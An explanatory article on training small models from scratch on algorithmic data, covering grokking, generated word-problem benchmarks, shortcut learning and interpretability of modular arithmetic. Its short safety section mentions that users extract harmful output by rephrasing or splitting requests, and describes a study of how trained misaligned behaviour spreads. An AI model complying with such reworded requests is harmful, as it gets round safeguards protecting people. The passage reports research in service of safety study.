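# Algorithmic data as a testbed: how models learn rules from scratch, and what this shows about AI safety

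## What is algorithmic data, and why train models on it from scratch?

Algorithmic data are training examples for a machine-learning model that a short computer program generates from explicit rules. A simple case is addition modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, as hours do on a clock, so 60 + 50 gives 13. A few lines of code can print all 9,409 sums with their answers. A researcher then trains a small neural network on a random half of the sums and tests whether it can answer the other half.

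In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) ran experiments of this kind with addition and eleven other operations. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 14 comes after 13, or that either has two digits. The network could learn about a symbol only from the equations containing it, so the task resembled filling in a Sudoku grid. On a variety of tables, the network filled every blank correctly, though sometimes only long after it had fitted all its training equations, a delay they named grokking.

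Algorithmic data is data for which an explicit program with known rules, called the generator, produces both the examples and their correct answers. It includes arithmetic, sorted lists, strings of balanced brackets and word problems assembled from templates. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses "procedural data" for the output of explicit algorithms and "algorithmic data" for a narrower set of diagnostic tasks, such as addition and sorting. The broader definition given here covers both.

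"Synthetic data" usually means text written by a trained language model, rather than algorithmic data. The SYNTH dataset, released with *It's All Training* (2026), is an example. It contains almost 80 billion tokens (units of text) in eight languages, all generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. By choosing the articles, its makers controlled which facts went in. But unlike someone who writes an addition program, they could not write down the rule that produced each sentence.

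Generating data with a simple program, such as one that adds modulo 97, also avoids the risk that a language model will pass on documents it has memorised. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), researchers trained a small model on physics problems written by a much larger model, and tested it partly on problems adapted from public documents. The larger model might have memorised those documents and reproduced parts of them in the training set. The researchers doubted that this explained much of their result, because the small model gained about as much on a private test (5.7 points) as on the two public ones (5.6 and 5.9), but they could not rule out a leak.

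### Models, training and tests

A language model works on tokens, which in large models are usually words or parts of words. In the addition experiment, every number is one token, as are the plus and equals signs, so each equation is five tokens long.

Most current language models are transformers, and so are most of the small models researchers train on algorithmic data. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions to later ones, so the list at the equals sign can include information about the two numbers before it. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and then a further step updates the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Power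 and colleagues used a transformer with two layers, four attention heads per layer, and about 400,000 adjustable numbers, known as weights or parameters, while the open chat models that outside researchers commonly study have billions.

Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and about 4.6 when the model spreads its probability evenly over 97 possibilities. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Power and colleagues counted the loss only on the answer, which is the one part of an equation that the rest determines.

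Training from scratch starts from random weights, so everything the model learns comes from the researcher's data. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. In one experiment, Power and colleagues trained networks from different starting seeds and stopped them all at the same step, by which about half had reached high accuracy on unseen equations. Because results can vary this much with the seed, a single run is weak evidence, and careful experimenters repeat theirs. Power and colleagues used three seeds for most results, and Jiang and colleagues used ten for their small models.

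Developers train large models in stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Researchers can run all of these stages at a small scale. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 more samples.

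The pre-training problems needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. A new problem with seven operations is an in-distribution test because the same process generated it, even if the model never saw that exact problem. A problem with 15 operations is out-of-distribution because it is longer than any in the training data. The term "out-of-distribution" is not very informative without a description of how the test differs from the training data, which might be in length, as here, in how parts are combined, or in format.

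The two sorts of test can give very different results for the same kind of model. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to turn written commands into sequences of actions. Their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right when they held back a random fifth of all commands, but the best result was 20.8% when they held back the commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training.

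### Why researchers use generated data

The most obvious advantage of algorithmic data is that researchers know the true rule, because they wrote it. A program can compute the right answer for any input, including inputs nobody anticipated before training. Often it can also check the intermediate steps. For example, Zhang and colleagues built each word problem from a graph of quantities and their dependencies. A second program converted the model's written solution back into a graph and compared it with the original. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer matched.

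A known rule also makes errors easier to interpret. In one of Lake and Baroni's experiments, a network handled about 90% of new commands built on "turn left". In the run they examined, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but fail on "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the words would probably not make that mistake, and readers couldn't detect it from the accuracy figure alone.

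The researcher also knows everything the model was trained on, because it starts from random weights and a generator produces all its training data. The researcher can therefore compare all the training examples with all the test items and remove any overlap. This check is needed because a correct answer is poor evidence that the model learned a rule if the same question appeared in training.

Outsiders can rarely do this for a large language model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics they disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Downloadable models only partly help. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*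 (2026) covers sixteen notable releases of this type, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Laws in California and the European Union don't solve the problem either, because they require only summaries of what the training datasets contain, as Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. A few developers, including a public consortium in Switzerland, do publish everything.

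The problem arises even when researchers invent their own test questions. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) studied rule-following on tasks that resemble invented languages. The researchers searched text collections for the openings of their test items and found only short matches, so they were confident that the models had not trained on all of the tasks and answers. To be certain, they concluded, they would need a model under their own control, perhaps one built for the purpose. They judged this infeasible because the behaviour they wanted to observe probably required models near the frontier. Training from scratch on algorithmic data does provide a purpose-built model, and it takes so little computing power that Power and colleagues' experiments run on a single graphics processor. But such models are tiny, and how much they reveal about huge ones is disputed.

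Control over the data also lets researchers change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Zhang and colleagues used it to study whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they can already do. Experiments on web-trained models had given conflicting results, and nobody could tell which skills those models had already learned in pre-training. So Zhang and colleagues fixed the pre-training problems at 2 to 10 operations and varied the difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning. They measured success on the first attempt and success at least once in 128 attempts, which gives a rough indication of what a model can solve at all.

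On problems inside the pre-training range, reinforcement learning improved first attempts but never the 128-attempt score. On harder problems it raised the 128-attempt score too, provided that the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what pre-training had covered. Each side of the debate had therefore been right about a different range of difficulty. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied how often pre-training had included simple problems in a second story setting. With no such problems, or with 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to that setting, but 1% was enough. An outsider could not measure or set that percentage in a web-scale corpus of unknown composition.

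*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) also required control over the data, to test whether the spread of difficulty in it shapes how a model's loss falls during training. On ordinary text, the researchers could record when a model learned each token, but they had no practical way to change the underlying difficulty without changing other things too. So they used generated tasks and changed only the mix of easy and hard problems, keeping the model, the training procedure and the meaning of the task fixed.

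Generated data also allow clean comparison groups. Jiang and colleagues found that early training on balanced brackets raised a small model's accuracy on a later retrieval task from 10% to 98%. To test whether the benefit came from the brackets' structure or just from extra practice with symbols, they shuffled the training sequences, which kept the symbols and their proportions but destroyed the structure. Performance dropped to the level of a model with no early training.

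### The safety motive

Developers test an AI system on some inputs, and people then use it on others. Good test results show how the system behaves on the tested inputs, but its behaviour elsewhere depends on what rule it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: users can sometimes get harmful output from a model by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A model that refuses one wording and complies with another has evidently not learned the rule its developers intended. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing cannot give assurance of safety because two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their answers in different ways. With algorithmic data, a researcher can create such a situation on purpose and then examine the inputs that ordinary tests would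 miss. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* to study how bad behaviour spreads. They trained a small language model from scratch on questions with two coherent answers each, labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", and measured how far training on the misaligned answer in one area changed the model's answers in others. Neither answer is harmful in itself, so the experiment examines how a trained habit spreads but leaves out the content of real harm.

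### Where the method came from

Machine learning has long used artificial tasks, and three datasets show how the present method developed. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) released bAbI, which has 20 types of question about people and objects in a simulated world, such as where the football is after John picks it up. In 2017 Lake and Baroni released SCAN, the set of 20,910 commands used for the 99.8% and 20.8% results. Earlier work on algorithmic tasks typically used near-unlimited examples, but the 2022 grokking paper by Power and colleagues used small, complete tables and withheld part of each from training.

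## How is such a dataset built, and what makes it a fair test?

Every generator picks a random problem, computes the answer from a rule, and writes both as text. The main families of generators differ in the kind of problem they pick.

Operation tables, such as the modulo-97 sums, are the simplest datasets because a program can list every item. String generators apply a fixed procedure to a random sequence of characters of any length. In one from *Attend or Perish* (2025), each problem gives a code, such as B1 E0 D1 A1 C0, and a string to translate with it, so ABBEDACABCD becomes 11101101101.

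A fact-graph generator creates fictional people or objects, links them by relations, and produces questions that require following several links. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on data from one such generator, PhantomWiki. It produces encyclopedia-style articles about 25 fictional people, along with questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?"

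A grammar generator starts from one symbol and keeps replacing symbols according to fixed rules. Balanced brackets need only one rule: a balanced string is either empty, or an opening bracket, a balanced string, a closing bracket and another balanced string. Applying this rule repeatedly produces strings such as (())(). PhantomWiki also uses a grammar to build its questions.

The last family consists of word problems generated from a dependency graph, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which others. These problems look the most like ordinary schoolwork.

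### A worked example, modulo 7

Take four quantities, *a* to *d*. An arrow from one to another means that the second depends on the first.

```
a ---> b ---> c ---> d
|                    ^
+--------------------+
```

The generator now picks a rule for each quantity, say *a* = 5, *b* = *a* + 4, *c* = 6 × *b* and *d* = *a* + *c*. It computes the values in the order of the arrows, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. So *b* is 9, which becomes 2; *c* is 12, which becomes 5; and *d* is 10, which becomes 3. The question will be what *d* is, so the answer is 3.

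Next, a template turns the graph into a story. One template is about a zoo:

> A zoo has 5 lions. It has 4 more monkeys than lions. It has 6 times as many parrots as monkeys. The number of seals is the number of lions plus the number of parrots. How many seals are there, modulo 7?

Another template gives the same graph a different wording:

> A bakery sells 5 rye loaves. Add 4 to the rye loaves to get the baguettes. Multiply the baguettes by 6 to get the buns. The rye loaves and the buns together equal the pies. How many pies are there, modulo 7?

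To make the problem harder, the generator can add an irrelevant quantity, such as "It has 2 more otters than monkeys." In the graph, an arrow runs from the monkeys to the otters, but no arrow leads out of the otters, so the new sentence cannot change the answer. The generator can also shuffle the sentences so that their order does not reveal the order of the calculation.

To write the solution, the program follows the arrows backwards from the seals, which tells it which quantities the answer needs. It then lists them so that each comes after the ones it depends on:

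> lions = 5; monkeys = lions + 4 = 5 + 4 = 2; parrots = 6 × monkeys = 6 × 2 = 5; seals = lions + parrots = 5 + 5 = 3. Answer: 3.

The otters do not appear. A model that trains on such solutions learns to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

This generator can make about 11 billion problems even if it always uses the same four-quantity graph. There are 7 possible values for *a*. The rule for *b* either adds or multiplies by a constant from 1 to 6, so it has 12 options, and the rule for *c* has the same 12. The rule for *d* either adds or multiplies *a* and *c*. That gives 7 × 12 × 12 × 2 = 2,016 problems. Choosing four names in order from a list of 50 multiplies this by about 5.5 million.

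No small model could store 11 billion problems one by one, but the names are interchangeable, so a model that learned to ignore them would face only 2,016 cases. A small model could easily memorize that many, since networks with about 400,000 weights in the grokking experiments fitted thousands of equations well before they could answer new ones. Ignoring the numbers as well leaves only eight patterns, because each of the three calculations either adds or multiplies. A model could learn a separate recipe for each pattern and score 100%, yet fail on a graph of any other shape. The number of patterns is therefore a better guide than the number of problems to whether a model could pass the test by memorizing.

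### The iGSM and GSM-Infinite generators

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a much larger generator of this kind, called iGSM. It draws a new graph for every problem, shuffles the sentences and does all its arithmetic modulo 23. Researchers can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of quantities stated in the text and the number of operations in the solution.

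iGSM also has quantities that no sentence states. In an example from Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the text gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and how many of each kind of organ a manatee has. The question asks for the number of organs in the marsh. The solver has to know which words name organs, add them up for one manatee and multiply by the number of manatees. A model that trains from scratch has to pick up these categories from the problems themselves, and any one problem mentions only a few of their members.

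Ye and colleagues counted solution patterns, treating problems as the same if they differed only in names, numbers, sentence order or irrelevant quantities. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion patterns, and problems with 21 have at least 90 trillion. Their model had about 100 million weights, or one for every 900,000 of the 21-operation patterns, so they concluded that it could not be solving the problems by memorising patterns. That seems right for whole solutions, but the count doesn't rule out shortcuts that work across many patterns.

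*GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to test existing language models on problems of any length. Human-written collections contain few long problems. In the test set of GSM8K, a well-known collection of school problems, the researchers counted only 26 with exactly eight operations. Finding the unstated totals in iGSM requires only addition and multiplication. To include subtraction and division, GSM-Infinite computes every value, then withholds one of the starting values, so the solver must work backwards from a total.

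In GSM-Infinite's graphs, arrows between relevant and irrelevant quantities point only toward the irrelevant ones. Most irrelevant quantities attach directly to a relevant one, so the sentences describing them use similar words. This fixes a weakness that Zhou and colleagues found in an older test, where the padding looked nothing like the problem. A model given only the 2,048 tokens that a search tool picked from a text of about 8,000 still scored up to 98.4% on that test. On GSM-Infinite problems, the tool could not separate relevant sentences from padding. Zhang, Neubig and Yue later chose this generator for their staged-training experiments, partly because it can express the same graph in different wordings.

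### Separating the test from the training data

What we can learn from a test depends on how its problems differ from the training problems. The table applies the five usual kinds of test to the zoo example.

| Test problems | In the zoo example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen items | New numbers in a familiar pattern | The model has not just stored questions with their answers, though it may still use a shortcut |
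| Unseen combinations | Two multiplications in a row, when training always mixed them with additions | It can join familiar steps in a new way |
| Longer problems | A chain of eight quantities, after at most four in training | Its method does not depend on a fixed number of steps |
| New wording | A graph shape that training showed only as a zoo, now told as a bakery | It has separated the relations from the story |
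| Cases that tell two rules apart | A question about the parrots, when training always asked about the last quantity | It follows one candidate rule and not the other |

To test a model on unseen items, the researcher has to decide what counts as the same item. Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to its pattern, computed a number from the pattern, and used that number to assign the problem to training or testing, so no test problem shared a pattern with a training problem. Kabra and colleagues separated whole fictional worlds, 31 for training and 3 for testing, so no test question was about a person from the training data.

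When a test uses unseen combinations, the result can depend heavily on which combination the researcher withholds. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes models trained on chains of operations on binary numbers, with one pair of operations left out each time. Accuracy was always between 88% and 94% on the familiar chains, but it ranged from 73% down to 28% on four of the missing pairs. The hardest of the four began with an operation that removes the last digit, so different inputs give the same output and the remaining chains give less information about what the missing pair should do. Testing only one pair could have supported either an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion, depending on the pair.

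Tests on longer problems mean little unless the model has mastered the short ones. *Attend or Perish* trained one model from scratch on six tasks, and on five of them the model scored 0% on longer inputs. On four of those five, it had scored below 20% even at the training lengths, so the zeros don't show whether it could extend a rule it had learned. On the fifth, counting upwards from a given number, it scored 100% at the training lengths and 0% beyond them, which is a real failure to extend a rule.

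A model trained from scratch cannot interpret a word, such as "baguette", that never appeared in its training data. A fair test therefore uses words from the training data in new roles, or includes a few simple examples of the new story.

A researcher has to think of the rival rule before writing cases that tell the two rules apart. Ye and colleagues found that their model almost never computed a quantity the question didn't need, and inferred that it planned its solution before writing. But Puduppully and colleagues pointed out that every training question asked for the last quantity in the graph, the one on which nothing else depends. The training data were ambiguous, because a model that always calculated through to the last quantity would have written the same solutions.

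Asking about a different quantity separates the two rules. If the zoo question is about the parrots, a model that selects what it needs will stop there, while one that runs to the end will go on to the seals. Puduppully and colleagues ran this test, devised by Ye and colleagues, on problems generated with 20 operations. Changing the question raised the share of correct solutions with unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Around nine in ten of the unneeded quantities lay on the way to the old endpoint, so the model had some tendency to run to the end. But more than 90% of its correct solutions had no unneeded steps, which a rule of always running to the end cannot explain.

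### Checking the steps as well as the answer

In the zoo example, a wrong solution can reach the right answer. Lions and parrots both come to 5, so a model could write "seals = lions + lions = 5 + 5 = 3". The arithmetic and the answer are correct, but the step uses the wrong quantity. Coincidences like this are common when there are only seven possible values.

Because the generator keeps the graph, a program can catch the error. The checker that Puduppully and colleagues used for iGSM reads a solution one step at a time and makes four checks:

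- every name in a step has an earlier definition;
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the graph prescribes;
- the arithmetic is right;
- the last step defines the quantity in the question.

"Lions + lions" fails the second check. However, the checker ignores which operation joins the quantities. It would accept "seals = lions × parrots = 5 × 5 = 4", which has the right inputs and correct arithmetic but gives the wrong answer, so the answer needs a separate check.

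Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million weights from scratch on iGSM problems with up to 15 operations, using only correct solutions. The share of right answers that came with faulty steps was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the faulty solutions at 23 operations had no arithmetic mistake or undefined name, so a reader could find the error only by checking the solution against the problem. On these 23-operation problems, the model scored 58% when only the answer counted and 40% when the steps also had to be right. The figures come from one main training run, though doubling the length of training made no difference.

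A network may compute something useful even when its written steps are faulty. In another experiment, the same researchers scrambled the words in the first tenth of each training solution. The model never wrote a solution that passed the checks, yet its answers were as accurate as before, even on the longer problems. Step checking tests what a model writes, which may differ from how the network reaches its answer.

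### Flaws that inflate a score

Unbalanced answers are an easy flaw to overlook. In the modulo-7 generator, 414 of the 2,016 problems have the answer 0, because anything times 0 is 0 and a zero in one step often carries into later steps. A model that always answers 0 would score 21%, compared with 14% for random guessing. The effect is larger in iGSM, where Puduppully and colleagues found that always answering 0 scores about 15%, compared with 4% for a random guess among 23 values, so a model that scores 17% may have no skill at the task.

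Test problems may duplicate training problems whenever the generator has fewer distinct problems than it seems to. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 training problems at random from the modulo-7 generator. With the names removed, these would cover over 99% of the 2,016 cases. Almost every "new" test problem would be a training problem with different animal names, and a search for identical text would find hardly any of these duplicates.

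Other regularities come from the way a program assembles its questions. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates logic problems, each with a paragraph of premises and a statement to judge as true, false or uncertain. To make an uncertain statement, the program picked a sentence from outside the argument, so the statement's words mostly did not appear in the paragraph. The other statements repeated part of the paragraph, and their phrasing often revealed whether they were true or false.

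Chen and colleagues wrote a simple rule that uses these two clues and does no deduction. It scored 71.8%, close to the 73.0% average of their human participants. When they gave the rule the generator's own symbols instead of the text, it scored 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten language models they tested. They rescored the models on only the questions the rule got wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and DeepSeek R1 from 80.9% to 66.2%, while the human average rose. Any dataset maker can run this audit, but someone has to guess the shortcut first.

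### When the sampling method creates the shortcut

A shortcut can also arise when every label is right and the wording contains no clues to the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using logic puzzles about a person called Alice. A puzzle in this format might state that Alice is kind, that kind people are calm, and that people who are calm and brave are wise, then ask whether it follows that Alice is wise. It does not, because nothing establishes that she is brave. Each puzzle used 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and a proof needed at most six steps in sequence.

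The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. The rules-first method picked facts and rules at random and then worked out what followed. The answers-first method decided which adjectives were true of Alice and then picked facts and rules to fit. Either method could produce any puzzle in the format, so a model that had learned to deduce should do equally well on both. The researchers trained BERT, then a widely used transformer, on 560,000 puzzles from each method, minus a portion held out for testing. The table gives its accuracy by number of proof steps. Guessing would score about 50%.

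| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

When BERT was trained on a mixture of both kinds of puzzle, it did well on both, but its accuracy still fell to 55.2% on six-step puzzles from a slightly altered answers-first method. The model was large enough for the task, since it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps with a set of weights the researchers worked out by hand.

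The researchers attributed this to statistical clues the model had learned, such as the number of rules. An extra rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules had that answer, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. To test their explanation, the researchers built a balanced version of the data, in which the number of rules mostly gave no hint of the answer. The original model's accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this version. A model trained on the balanced version scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first puzzles, up from the original model's 57.3%.

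Balancing this one clue meant generating ten times as many puzzles and discarding most of them. The number needed rises steeply when several clues combine, and balancing just one combination of three would have taken at least 56 times as many. Zhang, Li and colleagues concluded that nobody could remove all such clues from the training data.

Later work has confirmed the failure but made the conclusion look less final. In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment and got the same pattern of results. Training a similar model to write out whole proofs did not fix the problem. They then trained the model to choose only the next rule, and had an ordinary program apply it and keep track of what was proved. This combination scored above 99.8% on every set, whichever one it had trained on. The result shows that the model could learn the individual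 step without the shortcut, but not that a transformer can do the whole job alone, because the program did part of the reasoning.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, used the same two methods and found that the usual way of balancing puzzles by difficulty leaves another clue to the answer. When the answer was "false", the chain of conclusions that could be drawn from the facts tended to be short. They rebalanced the data by the length of this chain and added pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers. To make each pair, a program removes a rule or fact that the proof needs and adds a similar one that doesn't restore the proof. The correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02.

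Better data was not enough for a shallow model. Even with these changes and two others to the training method, an eight-layer transformer trained on rules-first puzzles scored 95% on six-step puzzles of that type but only 62% on answers-first ones. Adding layers, up to 128, closed the gap between answering immediately and writing out the steps first, for proofs no longer than those in training. The 2022 failure therefore seems to have depended on the data, the number of layers and the demand for an immediate answer. Vompa and Tammet caution that their paired puzzles do not remove every clue, and that a network may still exploit more complex ones.

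## Do models learn the rule or memorise the examples?

A network that has only memorised its training examples has no stored answers for the entries withheld from an operation table, so testing it on those entries should show whether it has learned anything more.

Power and colleagues found that the result can depend on when the network is tested. In their best-known run, they trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered almost all its training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

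The delay grows quickly as the network sees less of the table. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of permutations, where each entry gives the result of reordering five objects one way and then another. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to reach 99% accuracy on unseen entries by 40 to 50%. With larger shares, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose closer together in time. Grokking is therefore typical of datasets only just large enough for the network to find the rule.

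Weight decay helped more than any other training method that Power and colleagues compared. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that training keeps reinforcing stay large. Within a limit of 100,000 steps, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other methods. Weight decay isn't essential, though, since the division run used none.

The network did not learn the rule behind every table. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it only memorised the examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. But it did learn a strange-looking operation that divides *x* by *y* when *y* is odd and subtracts *y* from *x* when *y* is even.

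### The algorithm inside one network

Correct answers on unseen entries show that a network has found some method, but not which one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, with weight decay, to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they worked out the method it had learned.

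The network represents each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. The point for *a* lies at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and its two coordinates are cos *wa* and sin *wa*. To add *b*, the network turns this point through the angle *wb*. It computes the new coordinates with two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
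sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
```

A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the network needs no separate step to start again at 0 after 112. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score:

```
cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc
```

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With *k* = 1, *w* is a seventh of a turn. The coordinates of 5 are (−0.2225, −0.9749) and those of 4 are (−0.9010, −0.4339), so the identities give:

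```
cos 9w = (−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = 0.2005 − 0.4230 = −0.2225
sin 9w = (−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.8784 + 0.0965 =  0.9749
```

These are the coordinates of 2, because 9 and 2 fall on the same point of a circle with seven places. The table shows each candidate's score on this circle and on the other two circles possible modulo 7, which arrange the numbers in a different order.

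| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

On any one circle, two wrong answers score 0.62, but adding the circles together gives the right answer a much higher total than any wrong one. Adding circles matters more modulo 113, where the nearest wrong answer on a single circle scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They call these values of *k* the network's key frequencies.

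A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Nanda and colleagues also altered the network to see what it depended on. Its last step uses ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When they erased those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than if the network had given all 113 answers the same probability. When they erased everything else instead, the loss was half that of the unaltered network.

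### Progress that test accuracy missed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, when accuracy on unseen sums was still low. They used two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies contribute to the scores, so it falls as the circular method becomes usable. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed from the scores, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

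| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

By epoch 9,400 the network had formed the general method, but its results on unseen sums had hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, attributes this to noise that the memorised solution still adds to the scores. During the cleanup phase, weight decay removes most of the memorised solution and accuracy jumps. The jump therefore comes at the end of a gradual process that ordinary tests don't detect.

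Researchers can use these measures only after training has finished, when they know which frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they would need new measures for a different kind of task.

### Other algorithms for the same table

Small changes to a network's design can change the method it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The kind with ordinary attention used the method just described, which they call the Clock. In the other kind, they fixed the attention so that every position counted equally. This network also placed the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy, but it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

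The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. This midpoint lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum, so the line identifies the answer. But its distance from the centre depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, which adds a factor to every score:

```
|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)
```

In the modulo-7 example with *k* = 1, the extra factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4. It is 0.22 for 6 + 3, which has the same answer, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint falls near the centre. A Clock network would score the two sums alike, but a Pizza network would get a much weaker signal for 6 + 3 from this circle and would have to rely on its other circles.

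Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. On single circles from the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also built networks between the two designs. As they increased the strength of attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles.

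Sometimes a network looks disorderly only because researchers analysed it the wrong way. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to do so because researchers had used the frequencies that suit addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so 5 × 4 is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so this equals 3³, which is 6. When the researchers labelled each number by its exponent, they found that the network was multiplying by adding exponents on a few circles.

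### What networks learn about group structure

The integers modulo *n* form a group under addition, and the permutations of a list form one under composition. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. It has an identity, which leaves every member unchanged, as 0 does in addition, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Someone who knows these facts can fill in parts of a group's table without calculating. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks trained only on the tables learn such facts.

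Researchers found modest evidence that networks learn that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. During training, the networks began to give matching answers to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* earlier than to other pairs of sums with equal answers. When the researchers left a number out of training entirely, the networks' answers to sums containing it still matched across the two orders more often than chance, but the agreement didn't improve with training.

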